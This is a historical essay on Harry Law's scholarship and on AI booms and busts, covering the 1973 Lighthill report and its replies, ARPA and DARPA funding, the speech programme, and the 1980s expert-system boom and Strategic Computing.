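# Harry Law on AI winters, hype cycles and the Lighthill report

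## Who is Harry Law, and what does he write about AI's booms and busts?

Harry Law is a historian of science who writes about how researchers built artificial intelligence (AI) and how they and their backers talked about it. Since the field's founding in the 1950s, governments and companies have at least twice put large sums into AI and then withdrawn much of the money. People in the field call periods when funding for AI research and interest in it fall sharply "AI winters". The best-known British winter followed a critical survey by the mathematician James Lighthill. He wrote it for the Science Research Council, the public body that funded most British university science in the 1970s, which published it in 1973. In the United States, the main funder was the defence research agency ARPA, later DARPA, which made cuts at about the same time.

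Law came to the subject through doctoral research. The University of Cambridge lists his thesis topic as Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, and the history of AI in the United States in the late twentieth century. Its directory also lists him as a researcher at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and a fellow of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

Descriptions of Law as a DeepMind researcher are out of date. He calls himself a "former Google DeepMind researcher" in the newsletter description on Newsletterly's *Learning From Examples* page. The Cosmos Institute's *Research & Fellowships* page lists him on its research team under the institute's own name. It lists Seb Krier, who wrote a 2023 paper with Law on open-source models in the European Union's AI Act, under Google DeepMind, so the labels seem to show where each person works. Law has also told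 his subscribers that he now spends most of his time researching at Cosmos, which studies how AI bears on human autonomy, knowledge and self-government. The institute published his essay "The Last Temptation of Claude" in February 2026. His employer matters because someone who works for a leading AI company has a stake in how readers judge the field's past promises.

### What Law has written

Most of Law's contribution to this history is in two peer-reviewed articles from 2023. One, "Computer vision: AI imaginaries and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology", is about research on machines that interpret images. An "AI imaginary" is a shared picture of what AI will become, and such a picture can shape research and win support for it.

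The other deals with neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn the strengths of their connections from data. *Bell Labs and the 'neural' network, 1986–1996* follows a department at AT&T that trained and tested such networks on thousands of images of handwritten digits assembled by the United States Postal Service. Law's main claim is that researchers, executives and company spokespeople borrowed the vocabulary of neurophysiology, and so presented a digit-reading program as something that could capture and reproduce feats of perception. Law thinks this way of talking was pivotal, and he documents it from academic papers, conference literature and what Bell Labs people told the press. Those are good sources for how promoters described their machines, but weaker evidence on whether anyone who controlled funding believed the descriptions.

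Law's newsletter, *Learning From Examples*, is looser. Reletter's page for it counts 142 issues. Law bills it as "a history newsletter about the future", so analogy is part of the plan. He wants to know how the patterns of the past shape people's relationship with what comes next. "Bell Labs' last trick" starts with a bet that three men wrote down in Holmdel, New Jersey, in March 1995. One of them, Larry Jackel, thought the inner workings of neural networks would be revealed by 2000. "The Forgotten Man" is a historical portrait of Nicolas Rashevsky, a Ukrainian-born scientist who trained as a theoretical physicist. "The worst time to have a problem" begins with the look of AI companies' current advertising, which is more commentary on the present than history.

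The two journal articles, along with the Bell Labs post, are the best evidence of what Law thinks about booms and busts, since none of the five latest issues opens on an AI winter, the Lighthill report or government funding. His shorter comment pieces are mostly about policy. The closest to the subject of hype is "There's No Such Thing as 'Generative AI'", which he wrote for the trade outlet AI Business.

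### The story of two winters

The standard account of AI's history, which Law's and other histories repeat or revise, begins in 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The meeting took place in 1956 and is now considered the field's founding event. According to Silva's *We Have Been Here Before*, the proposal rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

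There were few machines to try this on. The historical review for the Royal Society's *Science in the Age of AI* (2023) puts the number of digital computers operating in the United States at 243 in 1955 and 75,000 by 1970.

Expectations grew as well. Marvin Minsky, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal with McCarthy, predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. He also advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* and, according to Silva, vouched that its talking computer, HAL 9000, was plausible in the near future. Around 1982, Minsky conceded that AI was one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

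By then the field had been through its first winter. The editors of Wikipedia's *AI winter* article date it to 1974–1980 and a second to 1987–1993. An encyclopedia that anyone can edit is a poor authority on what happened inside a funding agency, but it is a fair guide to the standard story, since this is the version most people meet. Around the two big winters the editors arrange a string of smaller setbacks:

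| Date | Episode |
|---|---|
| 1966 | Machine translation fails to deliver |
| 1969 | Critics attack perceptrons, early neural networks with a single layer |
| 1971–75 | DARPA grows frustrated with speech-understanding research at Carnegie Mellon University |
| 1973 | AI research in Britain shrinks sharply after the Lighthill report |
| 1973–74 | DARPA cuts back academic AI research in general |
| 1987 | The market collapses for Lisp machines, computers built to run a programming language popular in AI |
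| 1988 | The Strategic Computing Initiative, a DARPA programme, cancels new spending on AI |
| 1990s | Users abandon many expert systems, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project ends |

Expert systems, in the last row, were programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. They were the main commercial form of AI in the 1980s, and the second winter consisted largely of their decline.

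The dates are less exact than they look. Most of what explains a winter starting in 1974 had happened by 1973, and Wikipedia's editors later moved the end of the second winter from 1993 to 2000. The list also mixes different kinds of event, including an intellectual attack on one technique, a crash in the market for a specialised computer and a decision by a government office.

Another problem with treating the two winters as the same event repeated is that "AI" meant different things in each. The Royal Society's historical review treats it as a "suitcase word", one that holds many meanings. In the 1950s and 1960s it mostly meant symbolic techniques, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. In the 1970s and 1980s it meant expert systems. Neural networks, which go back to work in the 1940s that predates the name, have been one of its possible meanings throughout. So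 the 1970s cuts hit young, publicly funded research programmes, while the crash of 1987 hit companies with products to sell. Two cases this different are weak evidence for any law of boom and bust. Overpromising may still be a cause of both, but that needs to be shown for each case.

### Where the phrases came from

People usually trace the term "AI winter" to a public debate at the 1984 annual meeting of what was then the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Minsky and Roger Schank, another prominent researcher, had lived through the 1970s and thought that enthusiasm was again out of control. According to Wikipedia, they described a chain reaction, similar to a nuclear winter, in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press, funders make severe cuts, and serious research eventually stops. Three years later, an AI industry worth billions of dollars began to collapse,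 which helped popularize the term.

In *AI winter and AI bubble*, the linguist Brigitte Nerlich (2025) gives an earlier date, placing talk of an AI winter in the 1970s and the arrival of "AI hype", "AI boom" and "AI bubble" in the 1980s. For the phrase itself, 1984 looks safer, since it is tied to named speakers and a specific occasion, and the Berlin research institute HIIG also gives that year. (HIIG is less reliable on the Lighthill report, which it credits to Parliament, although the Science Research Council commissioned it.) The first period now called an AI winter did occur in the 1970s, and writers soon applied the label to it retrospectively.

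Donald Michie had led AI research at Edinburgh. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) wrote of colleagues who stayed in Britain through the "AI winter" that followed Lighthill's criticisms. He was not a neutral witness, since he had been on the losing side. The word "winter" suited that side because it suggests a temporary setback that the researchers did not cause.

A hype cycle is a pattern in which high expectations of a technology give way to disappointment and then to steadier use. The consultancy Gartner has drawn it as a curve since 1995. Willison (2024) summarises a version specific to AI from the programmer known as Glyph. Researchers discover a new mechanism and name it, and outsiders promote it as the road to true AI. When it proves not to be, practitioners are already quietly building it into useful products and playing down the AI branding. Then a new mechanism appears and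 the process repeats. Glyph finds this pattern in every AI boom since the 1960s. Research stops in the chain reaction that Schank and Minsky feared, whereas in Glyph's cycle the technique survives and only the label goes out of fashion. A bust can therefore look much worse from outside than it does to the people doing the work.

"Bubble" is a financial term for prices that have run far ahead of what the assets can earn. Nerlich notes that the phrase "AI bubble" spread in 2025 after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, compared the AI boom with the dot-com bubble of the 1990s. Others then asked whether he meant a bubble in the technology or in the markets. The distinction matters because investors can lose a great deal of money on a technology that works, as they did on the internet in the dot-com crash.

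Lighthill's 1973 report judged whether publicly funded research had delivered results. No one was then asking whether AI shares were overpriced. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), an article on the history of British AI, blurs this distinction by introducing the report as proof that worry about a financial bubble is nothing new.

### Money, attention and progress

People who argue about whether an AI winter has happened or is coming may mean a loss of funding, a loss of public interest or a slowdown in technical progress, and any of these can happen without the others.

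Money is the easiest sign of an AI winter to measure. *The prospect of an AI winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, requires annual global investment in AI to fall by at least half, so a loss of excitement alone does not qualify. This definition is sensible for the post's forecast to 2030 because anyone with the figures can check it. It suits the 1970s less well. Britain's winter is one of those the idea is based on, yet the country could have lost most of its AI research without halving global investment. HIIG's looser definition, an evident cooling of interest and research funding, covers the British case but doesn't specify how much cooling is enough.

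Private and public money can also fall together. Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, compares the expert-systems boom of the 1980s with the current one in large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. He argues that commercial potential drives the booms, and that the busts damage research funding and research trends as well as investment. If that is right, scientists who never sold anything can still lose funding when the market crashes. The argument fits 1987 much better than 1973, when there was little AI industry to crash and governments made the cuts.

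The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that public interest in AI peaked in the 1980s and that the research became more interesting after people stopped caring. He also agrees with the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who would have preferred the name "applied statistics", that "AI" has always been a fuzzy term, useful for marketing. If Haigh and Glyph are both right, counting the projects or papers that use the term is an unreliable way to measure a winter. When the name becomes an embarrassment, researchers have a reason to describe the same work as something else, so the count can fall even if the amount of work doesn't.

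Progress is the hardest of the three to judge, and the one to which Law's research is most relevant. His Bell Labs article covers 1986 to 1996, a period that includes the whole of the second winter on the shorter dating. Throughout those years, AT&T's researchers kept training neural networks to read handwritten digits, and the company kept describing the networks to the press in terms of brains. This shows that serious research and its promotion could survive the collapse in expert systems, though one laboratory with a rich parent company cannot show that the whole field was healthy.

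## What did the Lighthill report say, and what did it do to British AI?

Law's two journal articles are about American laboratories, so the evidence on the Lighthill report comes from the people who wrote it, replied to it and worked in its aftermath. Most of this evidence is in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which contains the survey Lighthill finished in July 1972 and replies from four scientists. In the published text, Lighthill never tells the Science Research Council (SRC) to stop funding AI, which fits poorly with the usual story that his report killed the field in Britain.

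### Why the council asked an outsider

The SRC was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, from several disciplines. It already had specialist advice from its boards and committees, but its chairman also wanted an independent view. He chose Lighthill, who held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge. Lighthill spent two months reading the literature and consulting researchers. He warned that his report was a "highly personal view" by a layman.

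The main British AI groups were at Edinburgh and Sussex. Edinburgh was pressing for a DEC System 10, the American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used. Michie argued that American laboratories were quickly building up a stock of AI software that British machines could not run.

Edinburgh itself was divided, as the printed replies to Lighthill show. Michie worked there in the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins in the Theoretical Psychology Unit. In his reply, Michie commended an SRC panel that had recently recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence. Longuet-Higgins, in his, mocked the panel for grouping projects together only because none seemed to require the study of human thought, a test that analytical chemistry would also pass. Michie also quarrelled with Sidney Michaelson, Edinburgh's professor of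 computer science. In an online discussion, *In Memorium* (2018), Michaelson's son George recalled that the two "fought like cats and dogs" over AI. His memory, decades later, is weak evidence about the SRC's motives.

The historian Jon Agar used Lighthill's and Michie's papers for *What is science for?* (2020) and found that the SRC had steered the report. Lighthill's arguments may still be good, but his verdict is no longer evidence of what a disinterested outsider would have concluded unprompted. Lighthill named some fifty people whose writings, letters or comments had helped him, including McCarthy and Minsky. Michie complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans but never asked for their opinions.

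### Automation, brains and the bridge between them

Lighthill sorted AI research by its purpose and gave each kind a letter.

Category A, advanced automation, covered machines meant to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print, recognising speech, translating, assembling products or proving theorems. Lighthill judged this work as engineering, comparing it with what conventional methods could do. A British firm had used classical control technology to build an automatic landing system that landed large aircraft better than human pilots did. The regulator had certified it after demanding a failure rate below one in ten million. AI had nothing comparable, and its programs for recognising patterns could not yet compete with conventional ones. Reading handwriting seemed "completely out of reach". Lighthill thought the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wholly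 wasted, and he called machine translation the most notorious disappointment.

Category C was computer-based study of the central nervous system. Researchers build models of how a brain or mind might work and compare them with experimental data. Lighthill thought the models had helped psychologists separate theories worth considering from those that could not work. The best models came from people who knew the experimental facts well.

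He found disappointments in both categories, along with enough solid results to make them look like normal science. But the two categories had little to do with each other. An engineer automating a factory need not care whether the machine resembles a brain, and a psychologist modelling memory need not produce anything useful. For AI to be one subject, something had to join the two.

That was category B, the "bridge", which Lighthill also called building robots. He used "robot" broadly, for any device or program that mimics human abilities without taking over a useful human job. This included chess programs and a program that conversed about toy blocks. The justification for such work was what researchers in the other two categories could learn from it, and Lighthill thought they had learned little. Robots with cameras and hands needed a great deal of computer time to tell apart everyday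 objects of very different shapes. After some twenty-five years, the best chess programs played like experienced club amateurs. He credited even that mostly to people, who had worked out the formula the program used to rate positions, while the computer only looked ahead quickly.

Lighthill concluded from the weakness of the bridge that AI might not be a valid field. He expected the field to split over the next twenty-five years, with automation moving closer to engineering and the modelling work closer to psychology and neurobiology.

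Lighthill's second conclusion, which has lasted better than his categories, was that programs worked when their programmers built in detailed knowledge of one narrow problem, and that general-purpose programs always disappointed. His favourite success was DENDRAL, which inferred a chemical compound's structure from mass spectrometer measurements and relied on careful study of how the two relate. Respected scientists were writing to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill thought it unrealistic to expect general systems that could learn and handle a large store of knowledge before the century ended.

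### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill, a mathematician, singled out one general cause of this disappointment. Researchers had failed to account for the combinatorial explosion, the growth in the number of possibilities a program must search as a problem gets larger.

If a program has to find a sequence of moves that reaches a goal, with *n* choices at each of *r* steps, there are *n*^*r* possible paths. Ten choices at each of ten steps give 10^10 paths, and twenty steps give 10^20. A computer that checks a billion paths a second takes ten seconds to search the first set and more than 3,000 years to search the second, though the sequence is only twice as long. A machine a thousand times faster can search only three more steps in the same time. Lighthill saw this effect in theorem proving, where the growth in the number of paths quickly outpaced any gain in computing power.

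A program can avoid checking most of the paths by using a heuristic, a rule of thumb for where to look. If the heuristic discards eight of the ten choices at every step, the twenty-step problem shrinks to 2^20 paths, about a million, though it may discard the right one. In his reply, Roger Needham of Cambridge's Computer Laboratory gave two everyday examples: looking in the file marked "SRC" for a letter from the SRC, and going first to London when travelling from Cambridge to Edinburgh.

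Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked, but he objected that people supplied them, so the intelligence in the program was human. He also doubted that they would be enough once a program had to deal with a large body of knowledge. Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, replied that the first objection missed the point, because AI researchers were trying to find out, among other things, how to put knowledge into a form that a program can use. He called the second "almost an act of faith", since nobody could yet know how much heuristics could do.

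Sutherland had the stronger argument here. Lighthill's arithmetic shows that blind search fails, which AI researchers had known for years, but it doesn't show how far a well-informed search can get. Sutherland also admitted, however, that no solution was in sight for making a program create its own heuristics, which was most of what Lighthill meant when he called the general-purpose program remote.

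### Was there anything in the middle?

The bigger dispute was over category B. Sutherland redefined B to stand for "basic" research, which aimed to work out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not they are economical or used by any animal. On this view, B does not depend on categories A and C for its justification. Sutherland thought that most of the useful ideas had started in B and spread outwards, including the list-processing languages that programmers elsewhere had taken up.

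The test case was a thesis by Terry Winograd of MIT. His program accepted instructions in English about blocks on an imaginary table, carried them out, asked for clarification when they were ambiguous and answered questions about what it had done. Lighthill admired it so much that he added a postscript about it. But he credited it mainly to the study of language, in category C, and expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent it from being extended to a much wider world. He remarked that one swallow does not make a summer. Sutherland answered that Winograd had drawn on ten years of earlier work in category B, the bridge, including programming languages developed by others. If Sutherland was right, Lighthill had credited the bridge's best result to another category before declaring the bridge a failure.

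Michie replied by comparing robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories. He argued that the link between aircraft design and the study of bird flight is aerodynamics, not "building wind-tunnels". AI's equivalent would be a theory of intelligence, which Michie conceded was at a primitive stage. His reply is a good answer to Lighthill's choice of label but a weaker one to the complaint about results, since researchers with a primitive theory are asking their funders to be patient. As the Royal Society notes, Michie also used his reply to argue for more money.

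Needham mostly sided with Lighthill. He pointed out that several ideas Sutherland had credited to AI were older or came from elsewhere, and that he had met one of the "recent" insights about language sixteen years earlier. He thought "artificial intelligence" was a pernicious label for a mixed group of activities. But he also wrote that it would be disastrous to decide that AI was a bad thing and should get no support.

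Longuet-Higgins took a position between the two camps. He accepted Lighthill's criticism of the technology and thought AI's main scientific value lay in what it could reveal about human thought. But he thought Lighthill was too interested in the brain's hardware and not interested enough in its software, meaning how people represent and use knowledge. He proposed calling the sciences involved "cognitive science". He had some sympathy for Sutherland's basic research because the same general problems kept turning up in all these sciences.

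The BBC then filmed a debate for television at the Royal Institution in London between Lighthill, Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory. McCarthy (1990), in *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, dates it to 1974, but he was writing sixteen years later. The introduction to the online edition of the report gives June 1973, and the video's file name also includes 1973, so 1973 is more likely.

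McCarthy recalled that during the BBC debate he tried to defend basic research by pointing out that scientists had studied turbulence in fluids for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill, whose own field was fluid dynamics, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. McCarthy was "completely floored", and disappointed when the BBC left the exchange out of the broadcast, because he thought it would have shown viewers how readily Lighthill gave up on a science. If this account from an opponent is accurate, Lighthill was at least consistent, and the twenty-five years he had allowed AI were short by the standards of other difficult subjects.

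### How much damage did the report do?

The encyclopedia entry *Lighthill report* quotes a widely repeated claim that the British government relied on the survey when it decided to end support for AI research in most British universities. The claim includes no sum of money or list of universities. Annual totals of SRC grants for AI before and after 1973 would show how deep the cut was, but the published symposium contains none. Lighthill offered no costed recommendations, and the published version omits his specific comments on British projects. Those comments may have influenced the council's decisions more than anything the public could read.

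British AI was also small and perhaps weak before Lighthill's report. Michie put the American effort at no less than twenty times the British one. Sutherland, who was defending the field, wrote in August 1972 that Britain had little first-class basic work and that much of it was about seven years behind the main American laboratories. He thought Britain lacked the people to spend a large sum such as £1 million profitably at once, so he proposed sending young researchers to America, buying compatible machines and supporting a few able individuals generously for five to seven years. Michie rejected the diagnosis and cited a favourable assessment of his group by the American researcher Nils Nilsson. If Sutherland was even partly right, the report cannot be the only reason Britain trailed in the late 1970s.

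Research also continued at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. From 1973 to 1976 the Edinburgh team worked on Freddy II, a robot that used a camera and a hand to pick wooden parts out of a heap and assemble them into toy models. The project went ahead after Lighthill's report came out, even though he had found this kind of work the most discouraging.

Even so, the report did harm. The introduction to the online edition describes a massive loss of confidence in AI across Britain's academic establishment, including the SRC, that lasted almost a decade. Martin Lam, a former civil servant who wrote the main article in the 1990 retrospect *Lighthill 17 years on*, tried to explain this effect. He had sat on a government research board and a jury at around the same time, and noticed that they behaved alike. Well-meaning people who were unsure what to think said little until someone voiced a strong opinion,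 and then they agreed with it. He thought Lighthill's report had influenced people in the same way, though most of them had never read it. Knowing that it was against AI was enough to tip decisions that might otherwise have gone either way.

Lam's evidence is an analogy with a different committee, so it shows that this could have happened, not that it did. Lam's account also conflicts slightly with Agar's finding. In Lam's account, the funders were undecided until Lighthill swayed them, but in Agar's, the council steered its own adviser, so it already had a direction in mind. The two accounts may both be true of different people. The officials who commissioned the report may already have had doubts, and its reputation may then have influenced the committees that later turned down applications.

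### Lighthill's predictions after seventeen years

Lam reviewed each of Lighthill's forecasts and judged that he had probably got more right than wrong. Companies were selling machines that read print, as he had expected. No system for recognising continuous speech had reached the market by 1990. Expert systems had become a modest commercial success, which supported his view that narrow, knowledge-heavy programs would do best.

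Lighthill had been too gloomy about translation. The European Commission was using a system called Systran that conveyed the meaning of official documents reasonably well, although people still had to edit the output and the system owed little to AI. Lighthill had also underestimated how far human knowledge could limit the combinatorial explosion. The computer maker DEC configured its machines with XCON and a companion program, which approached 20,000 to 30,000 rules and dealt with more than 30,000 components. Lam thought the verdict on handwriting, "completely out of reach", had mostly held, but suggested that postal codes might become an exception. The Bell Labs researchers in Law's article were already working on such digits.

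Lam expected the objection that the report was partly self-fulfilling, since work that loses its funding cannot succeed. The objection has some merit for Britain. But Lighthill's forecast covered the whole world, and the SRC could not stop work in the much larger American laboratories, though these had funding troubles of their own.

In his reply to Lam, McCarthy objected to how Lam had assessed AI. By accepting Lighthill's three categories, Lam had left out the scientific basis of AI, which McCarthy saw as a branch of applied mathematics and computer science. As an example of what Lam had missed, McCarthy cited the work of the late 1970s and 1980s on nonmonotonic reasoning. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels a validly drawn conclusion, but in everyday reasoning it often does. For example, people assume that a bird can fly until they learn that it is a penguin. Researchers had found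 ways to express this formally, which McCarthy considered an important advance that counting products would not reveal. He was less troubled than most of Lighthill's critics by the report's effects, and supposed it had done little harm "except to the British competitive position".

### The money comes back

In September 1982 the SRC, by then renamed the Science and Engineering Research Council, held a review meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems". It accepted the findings, which became one part of the Alvey programme, and that programme brought large-scale public funding back to British AI in 1983. Lam attributes the revival mainly to Japan's Fifth Generation project, so the funding seems to have returned because of foreign competition rather than any change of mind about Lighthill's arguments.

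The new name left out "artificial intelligence" and covered programs that combine machine reasoning with knowledge organised by people. Lam observed that such systems fit well into category A, the practical automation Lighthill was willing to support. The official reviewer of this part of Alvey estimated that it had added 150 or 200 professional staff to academic AI research. But Lam thought the programme had so far accumulated means rather than finished products, and he asked whether AI was still promising "jam tomorrow". McCarthy, by contrast, thought the officials behind Alvey had ignored science in pursuit of competitive advantage, and he was willing to bet that the expert systems of 2010 would owe little to the applied projects of the 1980s and 1990s.

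## Why did American funding for AI rise and fall, and did research stop?

American AI started with a small private grant. In 1955 the Rockefeller Foundation agreed to pay $7,500 towards the Dartmouth summer meeting, mostly for academics' salaries and expenses. Funding became much larger from 1962, when ARPA opened its Information Processing Techniques Office, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing. The office's first director, J.C.R. Licklider, justified AI as a key to better military command and control systems. ARPA paid for Project MAC, an MIT project on time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. Project MAC had about $2.3 million a year and spent roughly a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives.

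In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), the historian Thomas Haigh describes how ARPA supported well-connected groups without competitive review and did not hold them to particular results. Licklider had taught at MIT before joining the agency and later returned to run Project MAC. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford.

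### How MIT promoted the future

Law's *Computer vision* is about the visions of the future that MIT's computer scientists presented to the American public in the 1960s, and has little to do with machines that interpret images. Law asks what the scientists gained from presenting these visions, and argues that they were resisting the government's attempts to steer research.

The government had a great deal of leverage over MIT. By Law's figures, sponsored research made up about 80 per cent of the university's operating budget in the 1960s, and federal agencies supplied 96 per cent of the sponsored money in 1969. Law argues that MIT's researchers could still push back because so much expertise had collected there, and that they did so partly by telling the public what computing would become.

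Law draws his examples from film, television and print. He treats HAL 9000, the computer in *2001*, as a "diegetic prototype", a fictional machine that makes a real technology look useful and achievable. He argues that Minsky used HAL to promote symbolic AI, the approach Minsky favoured. In "The Thinking Machine", a 1961 programme that MIT made with the broadcaster CBS, the laboratory director Jerome Wiesner predicted that computing would start a revolution and change the face of the earth. Two years later, Fernando Corbató used MIT's own television series to present time-sharing, his speciality, as the way to bring computers to many people. At least six MIT professors wrote for the September 1966 issue of *Scientific American*, where only the author biographies mentioned ARPA's funding.

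Law also thinks Minsky used the press against rival researchers. In a 1968 *New York Times* article, Minsky outlined a machine to help construction engineers. It would need to use information about the properties of the objects it handled, an ability people associated with symbolic programs. The next year, he and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, their critique of single-layer neural networks.

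All this is good evidence of what the public heard, but Law doesn't trace any ARPA decision to it. The timing also fits his argument poorly, since ARPA began paying for Project MAC in 1963 and *2001* didn't open until April 1968. Licklider didn't need a film to persuade him, because he already believed in close partnership between people and computers. Haigh agrees with Law that the researchers had a lot of freedom. He calls AI's founders "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little of the abundant Cold War money to their own obsessions. But Haigh's account suggests that they owed this freedom more to personal trust than to publicity.

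The promises probably mattered more later, when sponsors started asking for results. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted that within a decade machines would duplicate the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information. AI had no products to sell in the meantime, so Haigh thinks the field depended on convincing a few rich sponsors that a spectacular success was close.

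### ARPA asks for results

Machine translation was the first area to lose American funding, after a damning 1966 report by a committee called ALPAC. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had set up the committee to review progress in the area.

In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department's basic research to work of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. During the Vietnam War, many Americans had come to think that the military had too much power over university science. Also in 1969, Lawrence Roberts took over ARPA's computing office. He gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line, which he then had to justify to the Pentagon and Congress.

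Researchers felt constrained, but according to the National Research Council, ARPA's money for AI at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much". The agency mainly asked for more interim reports and more tangible results. This is important evidence against a collapse, but the passage concerns the tightening under Roberts and gives no annual budgets for 1974 to 1980, the years people usually call the first winter. The Council's historians also relied mostly on published accounts and interviews with laboratory leaders, and made little use of the agencies' own records.

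Some people who were there blame Lighthill. Richard Gabriel, a programmer who studied at MIT in the early 1970s, says in an autobiographical timeline on his site Dreamsongs that the Lighthill report reduced MIT's AI funding in 1973. As a student, he would probably have noticed the cut without being well placed to know its cause. Haigh finds it unclear whether an attack on one British laboratory could have set off an international collapse. He points instead to a restriction in American law, which he dates to 1973, the year of Lighthill's report. But the Mansfield Amendment dates from 1969, so the pressure for military relevance cannot have started with Lighthill.

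The cut to DARPA's speech programme is the best documented of the decade. Roberts started the programme in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to continue for five more. He wanted a system that could understand 10,000 words spoken by anyone, but his advisers, including Licklider, recommended 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken by a limited number of people in a quiet room.

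Five years later, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY had come closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had fully settled at the start how to test the systems, so people at DARPA and in the field disagreed about the result. Some of DARPA's managers thought the programme had failed, and the agency ended it without paying for the second five years. The failure to agree on what would count as success mattered at least as much as DARPA losing patience with speech research, which is how the standard chronology describes the episode.

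The research carried on elsewhere. Two Carnegie Mellon students in the same project, James and Janet Baker, had worked on a program that relied on statistics, such as the probability that one word follows another. They left for IBM in 1975 and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. In 1997 the company released a dictation program that handled ordinary speech and had a vocabulary of 23,000 words. DARPA had resumed large-scale speech funding in 1984, and this time its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests beforehand.

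### Did the field shrink in the 1970s?

Haigh argues that the field grew. His main measure is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its membership grew by about 23 per cent a year in the supposed depths of the winter, compared with about 19 per cent a year in the four years before. The ACM's total membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978.

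He also looked up "artificial intelligence" in Google's Ngram viewer, which tracks how often phrases appear in a large collection of published English. Use of the phrase stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period usually remembered as a golden age, and then rose steadily through the 1970s.

Neither measure tracks funding. A graduate student could join SIGART even as DARPA rejected her supervisor's proposal, and the Ngram count includes books that attack AI as well as books that praise it. Haigh presents his figures as a first step and accepts that a DARPA slowdown would have hurt the elite laboratories most. TWiT, a technology broadcaster that interviewed him, summarises his view as a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon while the field grew elsewhere. *Strategic Computing* (2002), Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of DARPA's later AI programme, has a section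 with a similarly mild title, "AI Autumn".

Haigh offers a plausible explanation for how hard times at these few laboratories came to be remembered as a winter for the whole field. The people who worked there gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, another of his columns, he identifies seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977 and finds that all eight of their authors held degrees from MIT or Stanford. Historians can repeat the mistake by studying the same places. Law's own two studies are about MIT and Bell Labs, and *Histories of artificial intelligence*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried his Bell Labs article, makes a related argument against concentrating on a small set of elite academic pursuits.

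On Haigh's evidence, the United States did not have an AI winter in the 1970s, if that means a sharp fall in both money and interest. Interest rose, and nobody has produced budget figures that show a general collapse. As the standard story says, machine translation lost its funding, DARPA closed the speech programme, and the leading laboratories had to work under harder terms, but the AI community did not shrink. Some researchers who lost a sponsor moved to another subject within AI. Peter Hart had worked on robots at the Stanford Research Institute until ARPA's money ran out. He then made his name with PROSPECTOR, an expert system for geologists, ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services company Schlumberger, and in 1983 co-founded a company to sell expert systems.

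### Japan, DARPA and the expert-system bust

Fear of Japan brought public money back on a large scale. Brewminate recounts that in 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build parallel computers that could reason logically and handle natural language. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor behind DENDRAL, led a campaign to present the project as a threat to the American economy. Haigh reports that he warned Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Feigenbaum wanted massive public investment in expert systems, and he stood to gain from the alarm because he had co-founded three companies.

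DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI and the hardware to run it. The agency sold it to Congress on its military uses: a vehicle that drove itself, an automated assistant for pilots, and software for managing battles. In Law's account, scientists in the 1960s had promoted the future partly to influence their sponsor, and now the sponsor was promoting it too. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, reports that when the two asked DARPA people to name one document from the programme that a historian could accept at face value, nobody could think of one.

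The programme bet on making expert systems larger and faster. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA promised systems with 30,000 rules that would apply 12,000 a second, at least 120 times as fast. Faster computers arrived, but programmers still had to work out which rules to write, and it proved very hard to extract an expert's knowledge on that scale or to connect rules to raw data such as camera images.

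The self-driving vehicle ran into the second problem. Its vision system could find the edge of a road on one test and lose it on the next. Shadows, patches of asphalt, dirt tracked onto the road and low autumn sun glinting off pebbles in the surface all caused errors. Engineers added a mechanism to turn the camera on bends, but the 40-pound camera stripped the mechanism's gears whenever the vehicle stopped suddenly. Under pressure to pass each public demonstration, the contractor concentrated on the abilities needed for the next one and neglected more general abilities.

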